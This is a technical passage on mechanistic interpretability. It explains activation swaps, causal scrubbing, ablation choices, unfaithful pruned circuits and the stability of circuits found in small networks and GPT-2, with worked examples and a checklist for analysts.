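McCracken and colleagues note that every neuron whose input follows a sine wave satisfies their definition, so the template is broad, and networks with such neurons fit it almost automatically. The main evidence for the template is that replacing neurons with fitted waves preserved accuracy across many architectures and training settings. They compare the template to a search algorithm that one program implements with a linked list and another with a queue, and accept that "very different" Clock and Pizza circuits can compute the same features. Their account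 keeps the distinction between Clock and Pizza but places it at a lower level of description.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyse networks without attention that add the two inputs before a single hidden layer. Each neuron's input is proportional to cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), where the phase φ differs between neurons. The dependence on a − b is therefore built in. If the neurons square their inputs, each one's contribution contains the Clock logit multiplied by cos²(w(a − b)/2), plus unwanted terms that depend on φ. Those terms cancel when the phases are evenly spread. With every frequency present in equal strength, the logit for c is proportional to

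−1 + (p/2) · [c = a + b] + (p/4) · ([c = 2a] + [c = 2b]),

where p is the modulus and each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 if not. The false peaks are at 2a and 2b, as in the expansion of the Pizza's logits. The network still gets the right answer because the true peak is higher.

They also trained a network with ReLU neurons and then replaced the ReLU with other functions. With |x|, x² or x⁴, the network still answered every pair correctly. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for their modulus of 23. So the same weights work whether the factor is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| or its square, and we can't tell from accuracy which one a network uses.

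Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the two architectures learn different algorithms. They plotted the inputs to all first-layer neurons of one frequency for every input pair. In Zhong and colleagues' Clock network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as in the Pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock doesn't arise naturally. They also recalculated both of Zhong and colleagues' measures over all inputs for many networks, and found that neither measure always separated ordinary attention from constant attention.

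That overlap is weaker evidence against Zhong and colleagues' classification than it seems, because they classify networks by how they respond to inputs, not by architecture, and had already reported a Pizza network with ordinary attention. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own statistics, the two groups still differed very strongly in gradient symmetricity.

The disc is stronger evidence, because a circle gives no information about the sum for pairs at the disc's exact centre. But a shared disc in the first layer doesn't determine how the logits depend on a − b. Without biases, a ReLU layer's outputs must shrink proportionally as points approach the centre, but with biases they can stay more nearly constant. The remaining 1% of the variance might also matter, which could be tested by projecting the Clock network's first-layer inputs onto the disc and checking its accuracy on pairs that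 are nearly opposite.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have made it hard to defend the view that trained networks divide neatly into two types. Networks still differ in how strongly their logits depend on a − b, however, and this matters in practice. If Model A is pruned to one circle, it will fail for particular values of a − b, and a reader could not tell which ones from a list of the most important frequencies.

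## Swapping activations between inputs to test a claimed algorithm

An activation swap combines varying the input with intervening on an activation. The analyst runs the network on a second input and copies one component's activation from that run into a run on the first input. Because the copied activation carries information about a known input, the analyst can use the claimed algorithm to predict which wrong answer the network should give.

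### Carrying out a swap

Suppose an analyst believes that a network adds three numbers in two steps, first p = a + b and then p + c, and that one component carries p.

1. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a second input, the donor, say (2, 4, 7), and record the component's activation.
3. Run the base input again with the component held at the recorded activation, and recompute everything downstream.
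4. Run the algorithm on the base input with p set to its value on the donor. Here p is 2 + 4 = 6, so the algorithm gives 6 + 3 = 9.
5. Compare the network's output with this prediction.

The donor's numbers are larger than the base's by 1, 2 and 4, so the output shows which of them the component brought across.

| What the component carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
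| a | 7 |
| b | 8 |
| a + b | 9 |
| c | 10 |
| a + c | 11 |
| b + c | 12 |
| a + b + c | 13 |

An ablation score would not distinguish these cases, because it measures how much the output worsens, and ablating the component would worsen the output in every row except the first. Ablation therefore tests only whether the output depends on the component, while a swap can test the component's role.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, put swapping and ablation in one mathematical framework. A swap sets some variables to the values they would have on another input. Ablation also tests an algorithm, but a very coarse one with three variables, two of which feed into the third. The test doesn't determine what either of those two computes.

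### Scoring many swaps

Analysts repeat the test over many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The matching-digits network has four possible inputs and therefore 16 ordered pairs, few enough to check by hand.

| Claim | Pairs that match |
|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ together carry "the digits match" | 16 of 16 |
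| h₁ carries "x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0" | 16 of 16 |
| h₁ alone carries "the digits match" | 11 of 16 |
| h₃ carries "the digits match" | 8 of 16 |

The third claim is wrong but still gets 69%. The constant neuron h₃ gets 50%, because copying it changes nothing and the two inputs agree about matching half the time. So an accuracy well below 100% means little until one knows what an unrelated component would score. (One of the swaps of h₁ alone sets h₁ and h₂ both to 1, which no input does, so swaps can run into the trouble with unreachable states described earlier.)

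An algorithm can match the network on every swap even if the network doesn't compute the algorithm's intermediate values. For example, a network might store a, b and c in separate units and output h_a + h_b + h_c. Copying h_a and h_b together from one input to another gives the output that the algorithm (a + b) + c predicts, for every pair of inputs. The algorithms a + (b + c) and (a + c) + b also pass when h_b and h_c, or h_a and h_c, respectively, are copied, although the network adds all three numbers in one step and never computes a partial sum. If a single unit computed a + b instead, only the first algorithm would pass, because no component would carry b separately from a.

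### Causal scrubbing

A claimed algorithm also implies that many swaps should change nothing. If a component carries only a + b, then its activation on (1, 2, 3) should be interchangeable with its activation on (3, 0, 8), since both sums are 3. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, built a test on this idea that makes as many of these swaps as possible at once.

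Their example has three input numbers. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether z₁ is above 3, B computes whether z₂ is above 3, and D computes whether either is true, while z₃ and a fourth component, C, don't matter. It permits two kinds of replacement:

- A component that matters can take its activation from any input with the same value of the claimed variable. On (5, 6, 7), for example, A can take its activation from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3.
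- Everything else can take its activation from any input at all.

The procedure starts at the output and works backwards. It draws a random input that matches the original on D. It then draws separate inputs for A and B, which match that random input on z₁ and z₂ respectively, and continues this way to the bottom of the network. Hardly any activations then come from the original input, but if the hypothesis is right, the network should still perform as well as before. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

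Chan and colleagues score a hypothesis by the share of the loss it recovers,

(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original),

where L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct labels among the inputs.

They tried this on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and if, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. Based on earlier work on the network, they believed that an early attention head computes the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end, and that two later heads use this to check whether the counts are equal and a third to check whether the order is right.

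To test the simplest version, they drew a separate replacement string for each of the two counting heads, and each of these strings had to match the original on the counts. The third head got a string that matched the original on the order, and the rest of the network got an unrelated string.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
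| Two heads check the counts and one checks the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The counting heads also check that the first parenthesis opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with the source of the counting heads' information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| The same as the 93% version, with the order check split by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| Improved versions of both detailed accounts, combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
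| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57 and recover 87% of the loss on this scale. The 88% hypotheses barely beat this baseline, and the combined hypothesis does worse. The hypotheses look better when judged by accuracy, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74% of the time. The scrubbed network evidently keeps much of the relevant information but is sometimes confidently wrong, which greatly increases the loss.

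Chan and colleagues know that shuffled labels are a harsher baseline than a sensible guess. They chose this baseline because they want to explain why the network makes its guesses. They warn that the percentage means little as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

The comparisons have problems too. The simplest hypothesis left out the check on the first parenthesis, but its score of 88% didn't reveal the omission, because strings that pass one version of the count test usually pass the other. The evidence for the early head's role in the counting is also weak. The network recovered 88% of the loss when the head's activation on those paths came from strings that agreed about the count test, and 84% when it came from random strings. Adding detail to the position-by-position account raised its score from 77% to 84%, although more detail permits more replacements and should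 normally lower the score. Chan and colleagues think the network improved for reasons that don't support the hypothesis.

### False hypotheses that pass causal scrubbing

A hypothesis can seem to explain everything when the effects of the components it omits cancel out. Suppose one head adds 10 to the correct answer's logit, a second subtracts 3 and other components add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the first head predicts a total of 10, which is the full network's total.

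Chan and colleagues also describe a game in which a false hypothesis makes the network look far better than it is. The network has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that it can't compute. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always earns 0. The network guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, so it averages 0.25 points if the modes are equally common.

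Now suppose someone claims that the network gives the correct answer in hard mode. Scrubbing replaces each hard input with one on which the claimed algorithm gives the same answer. Half of these replacements are easy inputs on which the network happened to guess that answer. The scrubbed network is therefore right on half of the hard inputs and wrong on none, and its average score rises to about 2.6 points because the replacements were chosen using the correct answer.

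They propose fixing this by letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis. A replacement then has to satisfy both the original hypothesis and the opponent's addition, and a large change in the score means the original left out something important. In the game, an opponent could add that the mode matters. Hard inputs could then replace only hard inputs, and the extra points would disappear. Chan and colleagues had not worked out what to do when the two sides divide the network's computation into parts that don't fit together.

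### Mean ablation in weight-sparse transformers

Few published circuits have been tested this strictly. The circuits for quotation marks and brackets that Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse transformers are among the most readable so far. Across 20 tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Gao and colleagues validated the circuits by mean ablation. They say the circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, and that full confidence will ultimately require some variant of it.

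Part of the difficulty comes from the circuits themselves. Causal scrubbing requires a node's activations to be interchangeable whenever they have the same claimed meaning. To test this, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values. Many circuits still worked, but others did not. Some nodes seem to need more than two values, such as one that distinguishes text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

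Causal scrubbing also requires that each excluded node can take any value it has in the training data without harming the circuit. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this requirement alone much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless argue that mean ablation loses little. Chan and colleagues had objected that averages can put a network in unnatural states, change its performance unpredictably, and remove variation that it depends on. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural states matter only if the circuit depends on the excluded nodes, and should then hurt performance much more often than they help. They argue that unpredictable effects should also make circuits look worse on average. They answer the objection about lost variation by pointing out that ablating the circuit itself destroys performance.

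That last check shows the circuit is necessary, but not that the variation in the excluded nodes is harmless. The rest of the defence concerns what happens on average, but a pruning program searches many possible circuits and keeps a small one that performs well, so it can pick out the rare cases in which frozen nodes help.

Gao and colleagues have a good argument against relying on swaps between paired prompts. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them never disturbs the part of the circuit that copies the name, while mean ablation does. Early circuits based on such swaps scored well more easily but left out parts like this one.

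### Evidence that pruned circuits can be unfaithful

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories and pruned them in nearly the same way as Gao and colleagues. The circuits were again mostly smaller than those in an ordinary model, and they looked readable. Drori then compared the circuits with the models they came from.

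One test used a nonsense task that no model had learned. Given a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to continue with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but if pruning can find a circuit for a nonsense task, it can presumably also find the wrong circuit for a real one.

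Some circuits computed the right answer differently from the model. One attention head attended mainly to the name in the model but equally to every word in the pruned circuit. Uniform attention worked only because the circuit's remaining nodes were nearly inactive on everything except names. Individual nodes also changed meaning. One responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the intact model, and another distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit.

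The most damaging result came from varying the inputs. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. Drori pruned on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, where matching the first name's gender and taking the opposite of the second's always give the same answer. The full model was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of sentences whose names had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit that performed well enough on the opposite-gender sentences, but many of those circuits were wrong on nearly every same-gender sentence, apparently because they predicted the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name.

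Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than mean ablation in these models. A commenter who had run similar experiments was surprised, having generally found the reverse. Drori accepts that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The results are therefore evidence against pruning for small size and good performance alone, but they don't directly refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. Drori likewise blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

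Another commenter's explanation was that, in a large network, a search can exclude nodes that matter individually but whose ablations cancel in a way that produces the right answer. The commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which excluded nodes to ablate and which to leave running.

In the five-unit network, a circuit of h₁, h₄ and h₅ gives the correct answer on every input when the analyst mean-ablates h₂ and h₃ together. But an adversary could ablate h₂ alone, and the circuit would fail on half of the inputs. This test seems too strict if the claim is only that the answer doesn't depend on t, but it is fair if the claim is that the excluded units can be ignored one by one.

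*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports a related failure with a different tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to stand in for a model's MLP layers and is meant to be easier to read. In a Boolean toy model whose true circuit was known, a transcoder could turn a computation of several steps into a sum of one-step computations, and the resulting explanation still matched the model's behaviour. Swapping an intermediate activation in the original model should expose the difference, because later steps would respond to the swap, whereas under the one-step explanation they would not.

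### How many explanations fit a small network

Drori could expose the wrong pronoun circuits by testing them on new sentences. The network that adds three numbers in one step was a harder case, because three different algorithms passed every swap. Méloux and colleagues found that this can happen in trained networks too. In their small XOR network with 85 perfect circuits, they also looked for explanations that pass the swap test perfectly. They wrote down two algorithms for XOR:

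- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

They then searched the network for groups of neurons that could carry each algorithm's intermediate variables, and kept those with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. After they discarded redundant versions, 159 groups remained, including some for each algorithm. So 100% accuracy did not determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was. Reading the 85 circuits as logic gates adds another 45,543 explanations.

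One reason for such large numbers is that a neuron's activation can be interpreted in several ways. For example, if a neuron takes the value 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many of its two inputs are 1, a threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an "or" gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an "and" gate.

Swaps can still rule out algorithms. The matching-digits network computes the second algorithm, with h₁ and h₂ as its two intermediate variables. It can't be using the first, because inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same hidden state even though "A or B" differs between them.

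Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. As the width of the two hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal match between an algorithm and a group of neurons, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. These counts are probably too low, since the search skipped the largest circuits.

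The simplicity of the task may explain part of the problem, because with two binary digits as input, an explanation has only four cases to get right. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after about four gates. But the problem remained on a harder task. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

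### Two subcircuits that tie

*Which Circuit is it?* (2026), a series of posts on interpretability in toy models, examines how to choose among such circuits. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute XOR on slightly noisy inputs. The researchers listed every subcircuit and found several that gave the right answer on all four clean inputs. They focused on two, numbered 34 and 44.

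*How Far Can Observation Take Us?* tried to separate subcircuits 34 and 44 by varying the inputs. With noise added, 34 agreed with the full network's answers more often, but 44 seemed to follow the network's logit more closely near the input (0, 0). Inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10), didn't separate them either. The rankings also depended on how the network was trained. In a version trained almost without noise, one subcircuit tolerated noise better and another did better far from the training data.

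Next they overwrote individual neurons and checked whether each subcircuit responded as the full network did.

| Neuron overwritten | Values within the normal range | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | 34 follows the network slightly better | Most subcircuits pass |
| Outside the subcircuit | Both pass | Every subcircuit fails |

The extreme values were uninformative inside the subcircuits, probably because the neurons' activation function flattens at large values and hides any difference. The researchers take the failures outside the subcircuits as a sign that neurons left out of the explanation can still affect the answer.

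This seems true but not very surprising. If an excluded neuron in the last hidden layer has any connection to the output, a large enough activation will change the answer. Almost any circuit smaller than the network would fail such a test, so the result doesn't help much in choosing between 34 and 44. It matters more to someone who needs the circuit to keep working when the rest of the network malfunctions.

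Swaps gave a clearer result. In *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the researchers treated a whole subcircuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment, and copied activations between a clean run and a corrupted one. They measured four things:

- whether the clean subcircuit restores the answer in a corrupted run
- whether the corrupted subcircuit destroys the answer in a clean run
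- whether the clean environment fails to restore the answer in a corrupted run
- whether the corrupted environment leaves the answer intact in a clean run

Several subcircuits had perfect scores on the two measures that copy the subcircuit's activations. Subcircuit 34 alone had the highest scores on the two that copy the environment's activations, so the choice between subcircuits depended on testing the neurons that the explanation excludes.

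Testing whether a clean subcircuit restores the answer in a corrupted run can give a different result from testing whether a corrupted environment leaves the answer intact in a clean run, even though both tests combine a clean subcircuit with a corrupted environment. The network recomputes whatever the analyst doesn't overwrite, so a second-layer neuron that the analyst leaves alone may receive clean activations from one neuron and corrupted ones from another.

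The success is also limited because the researchers calculated these scores on only the four clean inputs. Also, "subcircuit 34" refers to a set of neurons that can be connected in several ways. All of those versions had the same scores, so the swaps identified the neurons but not the connections between them.

### Whether several explanations can be right

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether having several explanations of one phenomenon is a problem. Philosophers of science often accept this, because people ask different questions about the phenomenon or describe it in different amounts of detail. The Clock and the Pizza may be related in this way if both are versions of one more abstract algorithm for modular addition. But the thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found are rivals, because they deliberately held the question and the type of explanation fixed.

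A more practical version of the reply is that an explanation only has to let people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but give identical predictions.

The comparison fits the network that adds three numbers in one step. Whichever partial sum an analyst claims to find there, the predictions are the same for every input and every swap of the three units, so the choice makes no practical difference. The comparison doesn't fit Drori's pronoun circuits. Matching the first name's gender and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender give different answers whenever the two names have the same gender, and the model's answers show that the opposite-gender rule is mostly wrong. Subcircuits 34 and 44 fall in between. Either is good enough for an analyst who only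 wants a smaller network that computes XOR on clean inputs, but they make different predictions about the effect of overwriting a neuron.

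## Choosing the tests and wording the claim

Many of the problems in the earlier examples arise when an analyst runs a sound test but uses it to support a different claim from the one it tested. Following the steps below in order makes that mistake less likely, and reviewers can use the same list to spot missing tests.

1. State the claim, the inputs it covers and the result that would refute it. "Unit h₂ matters" is too vague to test in the five-unit network, which fails if h₂ breaks but never bases its answer on t, the input that h₂ carries.
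2. Vary the inputs and record activations and outputs, using every possible input if there are few enough. This shows which components respond to the variable in question, and gives the averages and normal ranges that later steps need.
3. Ablate the candidates with at least two replacement values, singly and in pairs. Zero and the mean are a useful combination, because zero removes a component's constant part and the mean keeps it. When resampling a pair, take both values from the same input.
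4. Check whether any input produces the resulting states. If none does, decide whether that matters for the claim, and check whether later units still behave normally.
5. Swap activations between inputs for which rival claims predict different outputs. Run the same swaps on an unrelated component for comparison.
6. Predict the network's behaviour on inputs that played no part in the earlier steps, and write the prediction down before running them.
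7. Report every setting, and report the tests that failed.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the last step matters. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same network behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and that warning applies to this list too.

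A single average also leaves out how scores vary across inputs. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit for indirect object identification scored consistently higher on sentences where the repeated name came first. They recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

### Choosing inputs, directions and metrics

Two older guides to activation swaps in language models help with some of these choices. One of them, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), compares two ways of altering a prompt for the indirect-object task. The first replaces a name with another name, and the second adds random noise to the vector that represents the name. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the correct name to the output gave it 58% of their attention on average. Replacing a name kept this pattern, with the roles of the two names exchanged.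 Noise split the attention almost evenly between the names, at 26% and 21%. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible. No text produces the noisy vectors, so adding noise is an intervention on the first layer. It therefore belongs under step 3 and needs the check in step 4.

The results also depend on which words are replaced. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name-copying heads when they altered only the second mention of the repeated name, but they found all three with nearly every technique when they instead altered its first mention and the other name. In their 2024 guide, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes to the prompt when looking for components and broad ones when testing a finished circuit.

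A swap can also go in either direction. Suppose the network gives the answer of interest on a clean prompt but not on a corrupted one. Copying a component's corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether its clean activation is necessary for the answer, while copying its clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that takes A and B as inputs, both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one.

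| How C combines A and B | Corrupted activation into clean run finds | Clean activation into corrupted run finds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B and C | C only |
| A or B | C only | A, B and C |

An analyst who swaps in only one direction can therefore miss two of the three components. A successful restoration is also easy to misread. Restoring C alone brings back the answer in both cases because its clean activation already contains the results of everything before it.

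Both guides prefer to use the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers as the metric. Probabilities can hide components that make the right answer less likely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 on the altered prompts, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. When they measured probability, they missed one of two heads that work against the right name. They found both with the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the logit difference can rise because a swap lowers the wrong answer's logit, so checking the two logits separately is useful.

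The compute needed to test pairs grows quickly. GPT-2 small has a total of 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, which make 12,090 pairs. One can start with pairs whose activations are strongly correlated, since in the linear case only those pairs have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Zhang and Nanda recommend testing single layers first, and groups of layers only if the single effects are small. This procedure would find components that share a signal, like h₄ and h₅ in the five-unit network. It would miss the cancelling pair, h₂ and h₃, because their separate effects are the largest among the units that vary.

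### Interpreting unexpected results

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation hurts and mean ablation does not | The network needs the component's constant part but not its variation | Hold the component at several values between zero and its mean |
| Ablating one component hurts but removing a pair does not | The two components cancel | Ablate the other component alone, then vary the input that both carry |
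| The component follows the variable but ablating it does nothing | The network doesn't use the component, or others carry the same information | Ablate it together with other components that follow the variable |
| Mean ablation hurts and resampling does not | Later layers react to an average that the component never takes | Repeat the mean ablation with later units held within their normal ranges |
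| Every ablation hurts | The replacement values do much of the damage, or the network has no spare parts | Ablate one position or time step at a time, using optimal constants |

Each pattern can have other causes. The first, in which zero-ablation does damage but mean-ablation has no effect, also appears when the metric is too coarse. In the five-unit network, h₄ fits this pattern when judged by accuracy, even though mean-ablating it halves the output z. If a continuous metric also shows no effect from mean-ablation, testing values between the mean and zero helps explain the damage from zero-ablation. A steady change in the output suggests that the unit makes a constant contribution, while a sudden jump suggests that later layers work poorly with values near zero.

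A hidden pathway can produce the second pattern. For example, mean-ablating h₄ makes answers wrong only if the extra unit g can still fire. Ablating the other component alone distinguishes the two explanations, because ablating h₃ alone does damage and ablating g alone has no effect.

The third pattern is common with probes. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that, in models that reason in their internal activations instead of in text, information can likewise be readable without being used. A joint ablation can show that several components share a task, but removing enough of any network will hurt its performance. The analyst should therefore compare the result with the effect of ablating the same number of randomly chosen components.

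With squared changes as the measure, a linear network can show the fourth pattern only if the two replacements come from different inputs. It is worth checking whether they do before looking for a hidden pathway. Resampling removes very little if the donor inputs all resemble the test input.

When every ablation hurts performance, as in the recurrent network that finds the second-largest number, it can help to choose donor inputs that differ from the test input in only one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this to make swaps into a clean run less sensitive.

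### How much circuits vary with the sample and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), among the researchers who found 85 perfect XOR circuits in one tiny network, have also measured how much a circuit changes when the analysis changes slightly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, they treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They found circuits with a family of fast methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each connection's activation, average the estimates over prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections.

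On the year-completion task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the sample of prompts, the replacement value, how they estimated and combined scores, and the pruning rule. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of the 330 circuits. About half of those appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 in at least 30%. They report that seven appeared in over 80%, but their list of frequencies has only four above that level. So the methods consistently excluded nearly all of the model's connections, but differed on most of those they kept.

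They also changed only the sample of prompts, by drawing 100 new datasets from the original with replacement (bootstrapping). They measured the overlap between circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.67, so two circuits of the same size would share about 80% of their connections. On the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, the circuits were identical every time.

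Circuits from newly generated indirect-object datasets (0.88) and from paraphrased prompts (0.89) overlapped more. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism may be more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. That seems doubtful, because a newly generated dataset has about as much sampling noise as a bootstrap sample of the same size. The two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts.

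The effects of individual connections also vary between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues calculated these effects exactly, the standard deviation was often about half the mean, and with the fast estimates it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts makes this less of a concern. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Much of the instability may therefore come from the cut-off, since small errors can decide which of many connections with similar scores enter the circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that borderline connections could explain some of their results, and that a measure giving more weight to important connections might reveal a stable core.

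Circuit size also affects the overlap. In one comparison on a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared three, for an overlap of 0.086. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.36.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- report the average overlap between circuits, and how much the circuits' error rate varies, over at least 100 bootstrap samples
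- explain their choice of settings, and say so if a mechanism appears only under some of them
- vary the intervention, for example by changing the amount of noise, instead of relying on a single version.

They tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their connections. The indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small fall below this minimum under bootstrapping.

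These are worth reporting, but a stable circuit can still be wrong. In the five-unit network, mean-ablating single units and keeping the top two would select the cancelling pair on almost any reasonably large sample, so the overlap would be close to 1.

### Wording one finding at three strengths

The evidence offered for a claim should depend heavily on the verb in the claim. Neurons 2 and 4 of ARC's recurrent network, whose sum is roughly the running maximum, are an example.

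The weakest claim is that neurons 2 and 4 carry the running maximum. To support it, an analyst can run random Gaussian sequences and compare the neurons' sum with the true maximum after each number. The analyst should also compare the sum with other variables it might track, especially the maximum one step earlier. Simple sequences such as 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 help to distinguish the earlier maximum from the current one. This test doesn't require ablation, but it can't support a stronger verb than "carry".

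A different claim is that the network needs neurons 2 and 4 for its accuracy. Testing it requires ablating them and comparing the result with the intact network's accuracy of 95.3%. Ten thousand random sequences give a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points for that figure. The analyst should try replacing the neurons' activations with their averages at each step and with zeros, both at single steps and throughout the sequence. Ablating other pairs would give a useful comparison, since nearly every ablation hurts this network. Even a large drop in accuracy wouldn't show that the neurons hold a maximum.

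The strongest of the three claims is that neurons 2 and 4 compute the running maximum. ARC supports this with the weights, which give the rule for updating the pair and show that the other neurons barely affect it. Swaps can test the same claim without relying on rounded weights. Suppose the network has read 3 and then 1, and the analyst overwrites both neurons with their activations from another sequence before the network reads a 2. The rounded weights predict the following results.

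| Source of the activations | h₂, h₄ before the 2 | Sum after the 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 (no swap) | 3, 0 | 3 |
| 5, 1 | 5, 0 | 5 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 3 |

In each case, the sum should be the larger of the donor's maximum and 2. The third row is particularly useful because the sum would return to 3, instead of stopping at 2, if some other neuron also stored the 3 and passed it back to the pair. To support the claim in general, the analyst would repeat such swaps on random sequences and at different steps. Because the real weights follow the rule only approximately, the analyst would also report how far the sums are from the predictions.

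These swaps test how the pair updates itself, but not how the rest of the network uses it. Neuron 6 takes input from neuron 2 but not from neuron 4. In the last row, the swap leaves the sum unchanged but changes neuron 6 from 1 to 0. So it would be wrong to say that the network uses the pair only as a running maximum, even if every swap gave the predicted sum.
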